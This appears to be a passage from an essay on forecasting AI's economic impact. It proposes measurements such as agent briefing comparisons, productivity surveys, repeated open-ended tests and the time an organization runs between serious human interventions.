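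The horizon correction is too small for a forecast of AI use, because even once agents are capable, old firms would still have to reorganize or be replaced by new ones. A forecaster of economic effect must also allow for weak links, without counting the same obstacle twice. If an estimate of how much AI speeds up a firm already accounts for slow human review, treating review as a separate weak link would make the forecast too pessimistic.

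### Measurements that would forecast better

Comparing agents' work with and without a full briefing from an experienced employee would give the most useful evidence for the horizon correction. Repeating the comparison with each new model would show whether the factor between the two horizons stays the same, shrinks or grows, which a single estimate such as Naam's cannot show.

Every few months, AI companies could also ask their researchers what they would give up to use current AI instead of an older model, keeping the older model the same each time. Tadepalli suspects that the wording would affect the answers, since people who readily report being 12 times as productive would hesitate to say they were 1,100 percent more productive. Ordinary firms could ask the same question, which would help show how unusual AI laboratories are.

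Firms could compare finished work with the hours people spend on it, including briefing agents and checking results. Code and contracts would count as finished only once someone used them. This comparison would reveal a review bottleneck that a rising task score conceals.

Open-ended tests are expensive to grade, but repeating a few may be worth more than adding another large set of questions with known answers. CRUX plans to repeat its tests as models improve. To measure organizational competence, testers could change a supplier, a rule or a colleague partway through such a test, and have experienced people do the same work under the same conditions for comparison.

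Researchers could also measure how long an organization can run without human help, instead of how long a task takes. At Anthropic's office shop, for instance, a record of how often people had to step in, and how serious each case was, would give something like a time horizon for running a business. If the typical time between serious interventions grew from a week to a month and then to a year, forecasters could extend a trend measured on organizations rather than tasks.
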